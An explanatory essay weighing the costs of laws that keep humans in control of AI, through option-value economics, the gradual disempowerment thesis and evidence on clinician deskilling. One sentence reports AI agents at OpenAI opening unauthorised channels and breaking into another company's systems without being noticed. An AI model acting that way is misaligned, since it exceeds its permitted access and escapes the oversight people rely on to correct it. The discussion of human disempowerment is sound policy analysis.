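# Option value and insurance arguments for paying the costs of keeping humans in control of AI

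## What is the dispute about the cost of keeping humans in control?

A human-role mandate is a rule that a person must hold a role, make a decision or be able to reverse it, even where an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do the work. Such rules limit delegation, which means handing a task or decision over to an AI system. Legislators usually defend mandates as a check on errors. A newer defence is that people who stop making decisions may lose the ability to take back control of them.

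Mandates to keep a person in a role also give up output, convenience or lives when an AI system would do the work faster, more cheaply or more safely. Economists can try to estimate this forgone benefit. Defenders of mandates tend to answer that the estimates omit the most important loss from giving the work to AI. Critics find that answer too easy, because defenders can claim that a loss nobody can measure outweighs any forgone benefit.

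### Two mandates and their legal state

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The legal category "high-risk" covers listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI that works as a safety component of a regulated product. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on its output, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For most systems, then, Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene but lets the system make the first decision. The rule for biometric identification is stricter. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in policing, migration,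 border control and asylum where the law considers the double check disproportionate.

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and under the original timetable all of its rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates in July 2026. The high-risk rules, including Article 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. By delaying the rules, the legislators gave up some mandated oversight for a time to reduce its cost. Their stated reason was that technical standards and national supervisors were running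 late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) allows only a licensed physician or another licensed and competent health professional to deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. The law firm Proskauer (2024) notes that the statute also bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on those grounds. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Cohen Healthcare Law's *California’s “Physicians Make Decisions Act” Regulates the Use of AI*. The California State Senate quotes supporters including the president of the state's medical association, who said that AI "should never replace the expertise and compassion of a trained physician".

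Rules that keep humans in control of AI are spreading in American health insurance. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) summarises a federal rule, in effect since January 2024, that lets Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within the public insurance programme for older people) use algorithms in coverage decisions but requires a physician or other suitable professional to review decisions about medical necessity. The American Medical Association counted four states that enacted laws on health plans' use of AI in 2025, and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) counted seven more laws the next year. Washington State's law, in effect since 11 June 2026 according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws*, allows AI as a tool but never as the sole means of refusing care.

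It is less clear how much human judgment these laws secure. PYMNTS reports that many state bills require a human sign-off without specifying how thorough the review must be. A hurried clinician who approves a machine's refusals in bulk might therefore satisfy some of them. Insurers object that a patchwork of state rules diverts money from patient care. Congress may also override state AI laws. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would do so, though it remains a proposal.

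### How economists estimate a forgone benefit

Estimating the forgone benefit requires knowing how much work the rule keeps from AI, how much benefit AI would bring to that work, and how long the rule delays that benefit. *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), provides the first two for 31 European countries. It uses a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In his figures for the United States, AI can perform 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, and using it is profitable in 23 percent of those. Where firms use it, total costs fall by about 15 percent. Multiplying the three figures gives a rise of roughly 0.7 percent in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

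For Europe, the IMF economists lower the adoption rate to 18 percent because lower wages make it less worthwhile to replace labour, but they assume AI can do more. Their preferred scenario yields a cumulative gain of about 1.1 percent over five years. They then estimate how much regulation would reduce that gain, assuming that a rule halves AI's reach in the tasks, occupations and sectors it affects. Licensing and training requirements for particular occupations reduce the gain by around 15 percent, the AI Act by a similar amount, and data privacy laws by about 10 percent. Together, the three reduce it by well over 30 percent.

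In absolute terms these are modest sums. Fifteen percent of 1.1 percent is about 0.17 percent of output. The paper has no term for years of delay, but adding one is simple if the productivity gain counts as an equal gain in output:

forgone benefit = share of the gain blocked × size of the gain × years blocked

A rule that blocks 15 percent of the full gain for ten years would then cost about 1.7 percent of one year's output, before discounting.

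The figure does not isolate the cost of human oversight. The halving is an illustrative assumption, a midpoint between no effect and a complete block. The AI Act scenario combines oversight with reporting duties and other burdens, and the occupational rules mostly predate modern AI and serve other purposes. The estimate may also be too low. If AI systems become much cheaper to deploy, adoption could approach 80 percent of the tasks that AI can perform, compared with 23 percent in Acemoglu's baseline, and the gains would grow in proportion. The task scores come from work published between 2019 and 2024, so a new estimate would probably start from a larger share of work exposed to AI.

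The method leaves out new industries and faster research, which could matter most. In a later article, *How Europe Can Capture the AI Growth Dividend*, Misch, Park and colleagues (2025) cite a long-run estimate that AI could add one percentage point a year to American labour productivity growth, and warn that rigid regulation could prevent even the moderate near-term gains. Because growth compounds, a mandate that held back a full percentage point of growth a year for ten years would leave output roughly a tenth lower at the end, a far larger cost than the one above.

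Where the work is dangerous, critics of keeping humans in control count the deaths that automation could prevent. The *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard*, a website about the wait for driverless cars in Washington, DC, estimates that full deployment would prevent 44 deaths for each year of delay avoided. It takes the city's 52 road deaths in 2024 and applies the 85 percent reduction in injury crashes that a study of Waymo's driverless cars found. If driverless cars covered only a tenth of the miles, the estimate would be 4. The calculation assumes that deaths fall as steeply as injury crashes do. It also depends heavily on the base year. With the 25 deaths that the site lists for 2025, the full-deployment estimate would be about 21.

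The argument predates the current wave of AI. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves found that introducing self-driving cars once they were better than human drivers, rather than waiting until they were nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. The Cato Institute's *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?* applies the same reasoning to trade unions, which it accuses of protecting driving jobs even though people die on the road as a result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has counted the lives lost to delay on a far larger scale.

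### What cost-benefit analysis adds up, and what it leaves out

An estimate of forgone benefits leaves out what the regulations gain, and Misch and colleagues say that their study is not a comprehensive cost-benefit analysis of the regulations. The standard method for weighing both is welfare cost-benefit analysis, which adds up what the people affected would pay for their gains and subtracts what they would accept as compensation for their losses. Gains and losses in later years are discounted, so at 3 percent a year, a $100 loss fifty years from now counts as about $23. A policy passes if the total is positive, which means the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do.

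In a hypothetical case, an insurer saves $30 a claim by dropping physician review, and patients would accept $20 a claim in return for the added risk of a wrongful refusal. The analysis shows a net gain of $10 a claim and so favors delegation. The result is the same whether or not the insurer pays the patients anything. The analysis also doesn't correct for wealth, although a poor patient may accept $20 for a risk that a rich patient wouldn't accept for $200.

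The method also omits a loss that matters more for this dispute: in ten years, there may be no physicians who still know how to do the review, or no authority with the standing to demand it. No single claim makes the difference, because the loss builds up across millions of separate decisions, each of which looks favourable. An analyst can include the loss only if someone supplies a probability and a price. The method also assumes that markets and governments will keep responding to what people want, so that mistakes found later can be corrected. One influential argument about AI is that delegation itself undermines this assumption.

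### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) begins by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people. People steer them explicitly, through actions such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions depend on human labour and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of national output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Shops stock what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because employers need their work.

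The argument is that both kinds of influence weaken together once people are no longer needed. A strike has little force against an employer who can replace the strikers with software. Consumers without wages have little influence on what producers make. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. Competitive alternatives to people in nearly every social function would be enough to cause this, even if no AI system seized power and no group of them plotted together.

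Kulveit and colleagues identify several pressures that would drive the change. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would lose ground to firms that hand over control. Training a human expert takes years, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Companies that employ people must meet minimum wage rules and safety standards and make payroll contributions, and few equivalent requirements apply to AI. People stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, so human ability declines before the machines arrive, which makes the machines more necessary. Any one institution might resist these pressures, but they spread between institutions. Companies that profit from automation, for example, can spend their gains on shaping the laws and public opinion that might have restrained them.

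This scenario bears directly on estimates of forgone benefits. In the milder version, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy in absolute terms and output grows quickly while their share in economic decisions shrinks. Every step of that process would appear as a gain in productivity figures. In the harsher version, people struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities even though the economy is rich by standard measures.

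The argument is conceptual. It doesn't estimate how fast human influence would decline, and its central claim is hard to test because institutions have always needed people, so there is no record of how they act when they don't. It also supports the worry more firmly than it supports mandates as a remedy. If a mandate keeps a person in a role the employer no longer needs filled, the employer has a strong incentive to spend less on the role and give it less to do, or to lobby for the rule's repeal. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of influence.

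Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios are "insufficiently sociologically specified" because they extend technical and economic trends but leave out most of the social mechanisms through which people take up, reinterpret or resist a technology. Jedlička grants that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback between institutions, but objects that all of it reinforces the danger. Societies in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies contain movements and counter-movements, conflicts of interest, and people who push back when they feel their freedom is under threat. Countries also adopt technology at different speeds. Such forces could slow the drift, reverse it, or end it in open conflict, possibly before the most capable systems exist, since people react to what they expect as well as to what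 has happened.

This is a fair complaint about how the scenario treats resistance, which Kulveit and colleagues dismiss mainly by saying that competitors will displace those who resist. It does less to show that the scenario couldn't happen. Jedlička's own list of neglected mechanisms includes lock-in, in which early choices become too hard to undo, and this would contribute to the drift. Recent law offers evidence for both sides. The state insurance statutes are the kind of pushback Jedlička expects, while the EU's postponement of Article 14 shows how easily compliance costs can delay such pushback.

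### The replies and the rejoinder

Those who would put human control ahead of rapid adoption differ on how far to restrict AI. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, argue that fear of losing a competitive edge cannot justify rapid adoption unless safeguards keep pace. They cite a case in which AI agents at OpenAI opened unauthorised channels in May 2026 and went on to break into another company's systems, while OpenAI noticed nothing until mid-July. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep The Future Human*, goes further and would stop the development of AI that exceeds human abilities, so that AI remains a tool.

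Defenders of mandates have three replies to the estimates of forgone benefits. Some point to people's capacity to take a role back, which depends on skills, training routes, institutions and legal standing. If delegation lets these decay, as studies of deskilling give some reason to fear, a society that regrets delegating may be unable to reverse it.

Others treat keeping humans in control as an option worth preserving, even if that means giving up some benefits. When better information will arrive before the next choice, avoiding an irreversible step now has extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. A related argument is that giving up these benefits is like paying an insurance premium against a rare but enormous loss.

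The most far-reaching reply is that cost-benefit analysis cannot price a loss of collective agency, which is people's shared ability to set and change their society's direction. On this view, the analysis adds up what individuals would pay within a social order but cannot value their shared power over that order.

Critics answer that option value and insurance arguments would justify any loss. They say a defender can always claim that control is worth more than the estimated loss of lives or output, and that the same argument would have justified keeping lift operators and manual telephone switchboards. They therefore ask defenders to state the largest forgone benefit at which a mandate is still worth keeping.

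## How does keeping control create option value?

Critics ask defenders of mandates to state the most a mandate should be allowed to cost. Option value theory can provide that limit because it compares the benefit people give up today with the loss they may avoid later. However, economists use the term "option value" for three different ideas, and only one matches the defenders' argument.

### Three ideas with one name

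The oldest of the three is about people who want a service to exist in case they need it. Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods*, argued that some individually consumed goods also have features of a collective good, so subsidising them can benefit society when private firms can't supply them at a profit. For example, a household that rarely takes the train may be willing to pay to keep a railway line open.

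Later economists defined the idea precisely. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines option value in this sense as the most a person would pay in advance to keep a good available, minus the expected benefit of having it. Suppose a patient has a one in ten chance of needing a human doctor and would then gain $100 from seeing one, so the expected benefit is $10. A cautious patient might pay up to $12 to guarantee that a doctor is available, and the option value would be the extra $2. Graham-Tomasi (1993) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that this extra comes from aversion to risk. Nobody in the example learns anything or makes a second decision.

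Quasi-option value depends on learning. Arrow and Fisher (1974) worked out the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for land that a government could either preserve or develop, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. For example, a forest may contain medicinal plants that scientists could identify only in some years' time. If developers clear the forest now, the discovery will come too late to matter. If the government leaves it standing, the government can decide whether to allow clearing once it knows what is there. Quasi-option value is the amount that this prospect of learning adds to the value of preserving the forest. It exists even for a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about average outcomes.

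The third idea comes from business investment, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made it widely known in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50 permanently, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building today has an expected net value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected net value of $386. The freedom to wait, which economists call a real option, is therefore worth $86. A firm that builds at once gives up this option, and Pindyck argues that it should count the option's value as part of the factory's cost.

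Real option value, as Dixit and Pindyck define it, is similar to quasi-option value but not equivalent. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, offered a proof that they were the same. Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in the proof, and Fisher conceded the point in 2005, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015). Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who waits, while the Dixit-Pindyck value measures what the freedom to wait is worth overall, after subtracting the best result available from deciding now. For one version of the widget factory, the 2015 paper calculates a quasi-option value of 227 and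 a Dixit-Pindyck value of 173.

Defenders of mandates need quasi-option value because it measures only what society gains from learning whether delegation is safe. Weisbrod's option value would be the same even if society never learned this. Fisher notes that it can also be negative, so it can't support a general case for keeping people in control. A government can use the Dixit-Pindyck value to decide whether to wait, but that value doesn't show how much of the case for waiting comes from learning.

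### A cost ceiling in two periods

Suppose a government must choose between handing a role to AI systems now and requiring people to keep it for one more period. Delegating now brings an immediate benefit of 10. In the second period, delegation brings another 10 with probability 0.8, or a loss of 60 with probability 0.2. Nobody can undo the delegation. If the government waits, it gives up the first 10 but can still delegate in the second period. The table shows the value of each choice.

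| Choice | If delegation is safe (probability 0.8) | If delegation is harmful (probability 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate now | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 − 60 = −50 | 6 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, keep the mandate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, delegate anyway | 10 | −60 | −4 |

If the truth will be known by the second period, waiting is worth 8 and delegating now is worth 6, so the mandate is worth keeping. A government that expects to learn nothing should delegate now, because waiting would be worth 0 to it. It would still do best to keep the mandate in the second period, when keeping it is worth 0 and delegating is worth −4.

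We can find the cost ceiling by replacing the immediate benefit of 10 with an unknown amount B. Delegating now is then worth B + 8 − 12, or B − 4. Without learning, waiting is worth 0, so the mandate is worth keeping only if B is below 4. With full learning, waiting is worth 8, so the mandate is worth keeping if B is below 12. The prospect of learning raises the ceiling from 4 to 12, and the difference of 8 is the quasi-option value.

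Fujii and Ishikawa (2011), in *Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry and Dixit-Pindyck option values under strategic interactions*, analyse a model with the same structure. In their formula, the quasi-option value is the smaller of the expected later gain (8 here) and the expected later loss (12), so it is 8. The Dixit-Pindyck value is only 2, which is the value of waiting (8) minus the value of delegating at once (6). The OECD also defines quasi-option value in this net sense, so two analysts could report 2 and 8 for the same mandate and disagree only about the definition.

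Graham-Tomasi prefers to think of quasi-option value as a tax. An official who ignores the prospect of learning values delegating at 6 and waiting at 0, and so delegates. A tax of 8 on delegating would reduce its value to −2, and the same official would wait.

With full learning, the ceiling follows a simple rule:

cost ceiling = probability of harm × size of the loss

Here that is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The later gain of 8 cancels out because a government that waits and learns the truth also receives it. The choices therefore differ only in the benefit lost during the wait and the expected loss that waiting avoids.

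Pointing to enormous future benefits from AI doesn't defeat the argument unless waiting would reduce those benefits as well as postpone them. A permanent loss of growth, for instance, belongs in B. The argument also doesn't justify keeping the option however large the forgone benefit, because the ceiling is finite whenever the loss is finite, and it falls as the probability of harm falls. If the chance of harm in the example were 0.1, the ceiling would be 6, and a forgone benefit of 10 would be too much.

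We can apply the rule to the earlier estimate, based on the work of Misch and colleagues, that a ten-year mandate might cost about 1.7 percent of one year's output. At that cost, the mandate would break even if it removed a 1 percent chance of an irreversible loss worth 1.7 years of output. The loss is huge but the probability is small, and whether the mandate passes the test depends on evidence about both.

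Without learning, the ceiling can be zero. If the possible loss were 30 instead of 60, delegating in the second period would be worth 8 − 6 = 2 even without new information. A government that expected to learn nothing would delegate later anyway, so it would gain nothing by waiting, and its ceiling would be zero. With full learning, the ceiling would be 0.2 × 30 = 6. In a case like this, the whole argument for the mandate depends on learning. Traeger calls the 2 the "simple option value", meaning the value of being able to act later without knowing any more than now. He shows that a decision-maker has to add it to the quasi-option value before comparing waiting with acting at once.

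### The conditions, and what happens when they fail

The ceiling of 12 depends on three conditions. Delegation must be harder to reverse than the mandate, information must arrive before the next decision, and people must be able to act on what they learn.

The value of waiting depends on whether people can reverse the delegation. If they could freely take the role back as soon as they learned of the harm, delegating now would bring 10 + 8 = 18 and avoid the loss, while waiting would bring 8. The ceiling would be zero. If they had an even chance of taking it back in time, the expected loss would halve and the ceiling would be 6. In general, the ceiling with full learning is the probability of harm times the size of the loss times the chance that people can't reverse the delegation. The argument therefore needs evidence that human capacity disappears, and it is stronger for some roles than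 for others.

Legislators must also be able to lift the mandate. If they could never repeal it, good news in the second period would be useless, waiting would be worth 0, and the ceiling would fall back to 4. *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, a policy paper from the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, argues that regulations are hard to reverse in practice, so regulators should count the option they give up by regulating. It cites a Deloitte estimate that 67 percent of American federal regulations have never been updated. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, since a rule may stand unchanged because it works. Legislators can also change a mandate early, as the European Union did when it postponed Article 14 before anyone had to comply with it. Still, a defender who relies on option value has reason to favour mandates with review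 dates.

The value of waiting depends on information arriving in time. Suppose the government learns the truth by the second period with probability q, and otherwise learns nothing. Waiting is then worth 8q, and the ceiling on the benefit worth forgoing is 4 + 8q. If the mandate forgoes a benefit of 10, it is worth keeping only if q is above 0.75. If q is 0.5, the government should forgo no more than 8. Waiting also forgoes more benefit when answers are slow. If both the truth and the harm took two periods to emerge instead of one, the government would forgo 20 in benefits to avoid the same expected loss of 12.

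Graham-Tomasi shows that better information favours caution only if it could bring either good or bad news, so that some findings would lead to a different decision. If officials would keep the mandate whatever the studies found, or drop it whatever they found, the quasi-option value would be zero. A practical test of a defender's sincerity is therefore whether they can describe the findings that would persuade them to delegate. The theory also assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone delegates. Where people can learn only by using a technology, the same reasoning may favour delegating sooner.

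People must also be able to act on bad news. Suppose the government learns in the second period that delegation is harmful, but firms or agencies delegate anyway. Waiting is then worth 8 − 12 = −4. Delegating now is worth B − 4, which is higher for any positive B, so the ceiling is zero. A mandate that will be abandoned whatever the evidence shows only delays the benefits. Any doubt about whether control will last lowers the ceiling in proportion.

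Competition can remove the power to wait even when everyone would gain from waiting. Fujii and Ishikawa study two players who decide separately and share the later gains. With the numbers above, each player can expect 4 if both wait. Suppose that a player who delegates first gets 80 percent of the later gain and bears any loss in full. Delegating first is then worth 10 + 6.4 − 12 = 4.4, more than the 4 from waiting, while the other player gets 1.6. The other player would do better to delegate too, so both end up delegating at once and each gets 3. With these numbers, cooperation breaks down whenever the first mover's share is above 75 percent.

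Fujii and Ishikawa stress the less familiar danger that, if the player who moves second gets the larger share, each may wait for the other to go first, even when immediate development would be better for everyone. The prospect of information can then reduce total welfare, which never happens with a single decision-maker. Both results suggest that holding the option requires the power to bind all the players. A hospital or insurer that keeps human reviewers while its rivals drop them preserves much less option value for society than a law requiring them all to keep reviewers.

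Economists have rarely measured quasi-option value, even for the forests and wetlands that inspired it. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75 percent of what respondents would pay for the improvement on average. The survey was small, and what people say they would pay for cleaner water is a poor guide to what a society should pay to keep its doctors in practice. Still, the two studies show that nobody should assume the option value is large.

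### Gradual adoption: the model of Acemoglu and Lensman

The two-period example treats delegation as all or nothing, but AI can take over some roles while people keep others. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) finds that some results about option value change when partial development is possible. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the same reasoning to an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology at a different time. Its model covers adoption in general and doesn't include human-role mandates, but it is one of the few formal treatments of when to wait before adopting AI.

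In the working-paper version of Acemoglu and Lensman's model (2023), every sector begins with an old, safe technology. The new technology improves faster, so the output a sector gives up by not switching grows every year. But the new technology may also turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. If a disaster occurs, each sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how productive that technology has become. Some of those sectors can return to the old technology, and the rest are stuck with the new one forever.

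In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society doesn't know at first whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a constant average rate, so each year without it makes people a little more confident that none is coming. People therefore learn about the technology's harms by waiting, without having to use it more widely. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn at the same speed however many sectors have switched to the technology. They also assume a risk-neutral planner and a discount rate higher than the new technology's growth rate, which keeps the value of future output finite.

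The planner switches a sector to the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where Qₙ and Qₒ are the productivity of the new and old technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the current belief that a disaster will happen, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that a sector can't switch back. The bracketed term is what the sector loses in that case, which is the old technology's output plus the lasting amount by which the damage, δ, exceeds what the new technology produces. ρ is the discount rate, and gₒ and gₙ are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

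This is the cost ceiling of the two-period example in another form. The left side is the benefit the sector forgoes by waiting a little longer. The right side is the probability of harm times the chance of being unable to reverse it times the size of the loss. The planner keeps a sector on the old technology as long as the forgone benefit stays below that ceiling.

Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they would suffer. As years pass without a disaster, the expected loss from adopting falls and the benefit forgone by waiting grows, so the sectors that would suffer least switch first and the most dangerous ones last. The pace usually quickens over time, because the planner waits to be fairly sure of safety before allowing adoption where a mistake would do the most damage.

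In an example from Acemoglu and Lensman, the initial probability of a disaster is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it is expected to arrive in 20 years. The chance of being stuck is one half, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

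A better technology should be adopted more slowly for two reasons. First, damage grows with the technology's productivity, so faster growth makes a disaster worse for every sector that is stuck with it. With a discount rate of 4 percent, damage that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of about $71. If it grows by 3.8 percent, the present value is $500. Second, delay matters less when a technology is expected to bring very large benefits far into the future. Starting a few years later removes only a small part of their total value, while a disaster would do lasting harm. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls to zero.

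Faster growth speeds up adoption at first but slows it later, when the new technology's greater potential for damage holds it back. With the values above, the adoption rule implies that the first sectors switch after about 9 years if the new technology grows at 3.8 percent and after about 18 years if it grows at 2.6 percent, because the faster technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner.

The result also depends on how damage is modeled. When Acemoglu and Lensman replace proportional damage with a fixed amount for each sector in their *Online Appendix* (2024), adoption is much faster, and a higher growth rate speeds it up further. The effect of growth also reverses when damage is smaller than what the new technology adds, because a sector would then benefit from continuing to use it even after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that many feared dangers of AI do grow with its capabilities,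 as with disinformation, which becomes more harmful as systems get better at producing it.

The damage from misuse plausibly grows as AI becomes more capable, but this is less plausible for some of the roles that mandates protect. If an insurer's AI system wrongly refuses care and no physicians are left who can check it, the harm depends mainly on how many patients are wrongly refused. A more capable system might well make fewer of these mistakes. For roles like this one, rapid progress could be a reason to delegate sooner. A defender of the mandate would need to show that the damage grows with capability before citing the model in support of delay.

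In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a firm that counts only its own share of the damage will adopt too early, and the sectors that adopt first may be the wrong ones. They give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax for each sector would correct this, but setting it would require detailed knowledge of the damage in each. They also consider a simpler rule that bars the new technology from the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date. They prove that whenever firms ignore part of the damage, some version of this rule is better than letting firms choose for themselves.

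Such a rule resembles a human-role mandate with an expiry date. The date is essential because the case for waiting weakens as evidence of safety builds up. With the values above, twenty years without a disaster would lower the estimated probability of one from 20 percent to about 8 percent. A mandate that rests on this reasoning should therefore loosen over time if no harm appears, and a permanent mandate would need a different argument.

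This reasoning is hard to apply to gradual disempowerment. Acemoglu and Lensman treat harm as an event that everyone recognises when it happens, so its absence is reassuring. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose influence slowly while output rises, and there may be no such event. A society would then learn very little from years without one, and a planner who followed the model would grow more confident while the loss accumulated. Society could learn by waiting only if someone measured the decline directly, for instance by regularly testing whether people could still do the work.

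The paper acknowledges that its inputs are uncertain. The 20 percent probability of disaster is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms, and the range of damage was chosen for illustration. The 40 and 60 years therefore show how the model behaves and shouldn't be read as a timetable. The paper also acknowledges that early adoption might help society learn or might increase the risk, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

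A society can partly control one of these inputs, the chance that a sector can't switch back, which depends on whether the skills, training routes and institutions for doing the work without AI still exist. If that chance were 10 percent instead of 50, with everything else the same and the new technology growing at 2.6 percent, the adoption rule would allow full adoption after about 22 years instead of about 43. Keeping enough trained people to take a role back could therefore achieve much of what a mandate to keep people in the role would, and could let society benefit from delegation about two decades sooner.

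## Can lost human capacity be rebuilt?

The option value of a mandate depends on how hard it would be for people to take a role back. Suppose an insurer replaces its physician reviewers with an AI system and regrets it ten years later. Some former reviewers might need only practice, but many will have retired, and their replacements would have to train from scratch. The insurer would have to work out again how reviewers share cases, check one another and handle appeals. A law or contract would also have to make their decisions binding.

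This insurer has lost four things: individual skill, a way for beginners to become experts, institutional knowledge, and its reviewers' legal standing to decide. Each takes a different amount of time and money to restore. Researchers have measured the loss of individual skill far more often than its recovery, and have barely measured the other three.

### A person's skill

The most discussed evidence that experts lose skill to AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths on the screen. The centres were part of a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others.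 The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the tool arrived, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change to give doctors time to get used to it.

The comparison covers 1,443 examinations by 19 endoscopists, who had 27.6 years of experience on average and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms. With the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3 percent, which is still below the original rate, although this difference could be due to chance.

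Other things changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled between the two periods, from 795 to 1,382. Hurried or tired doctors may have missed more. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggested they had only changed their habits. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) objected that the two groups of patients differed and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect detection. The later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it.

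The rate for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, from 0.062 per examination before to 0.063 after. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the numbers are small, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall of nearly half. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer another explanation. Doctors who expect the AI to spot growths may focus on exposing the whole bowel lining and judging which growths matter. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that only rigorous trials could settle the question. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other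 study with direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

Even if the Polish doctors did get worse, we can't tell from the study whether the loss would last, because they were still using AI on other days. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after AI is taken away. The researchers followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

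| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. The less experienced group's apparent gain disappears once the analysis accounts for who performed each examination, because some doctors with low rates did very few examinations in the last phase.

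The trial is reassuring but imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect fades once doctors stop using AI, but they didn't observe anyone decline and then recover.

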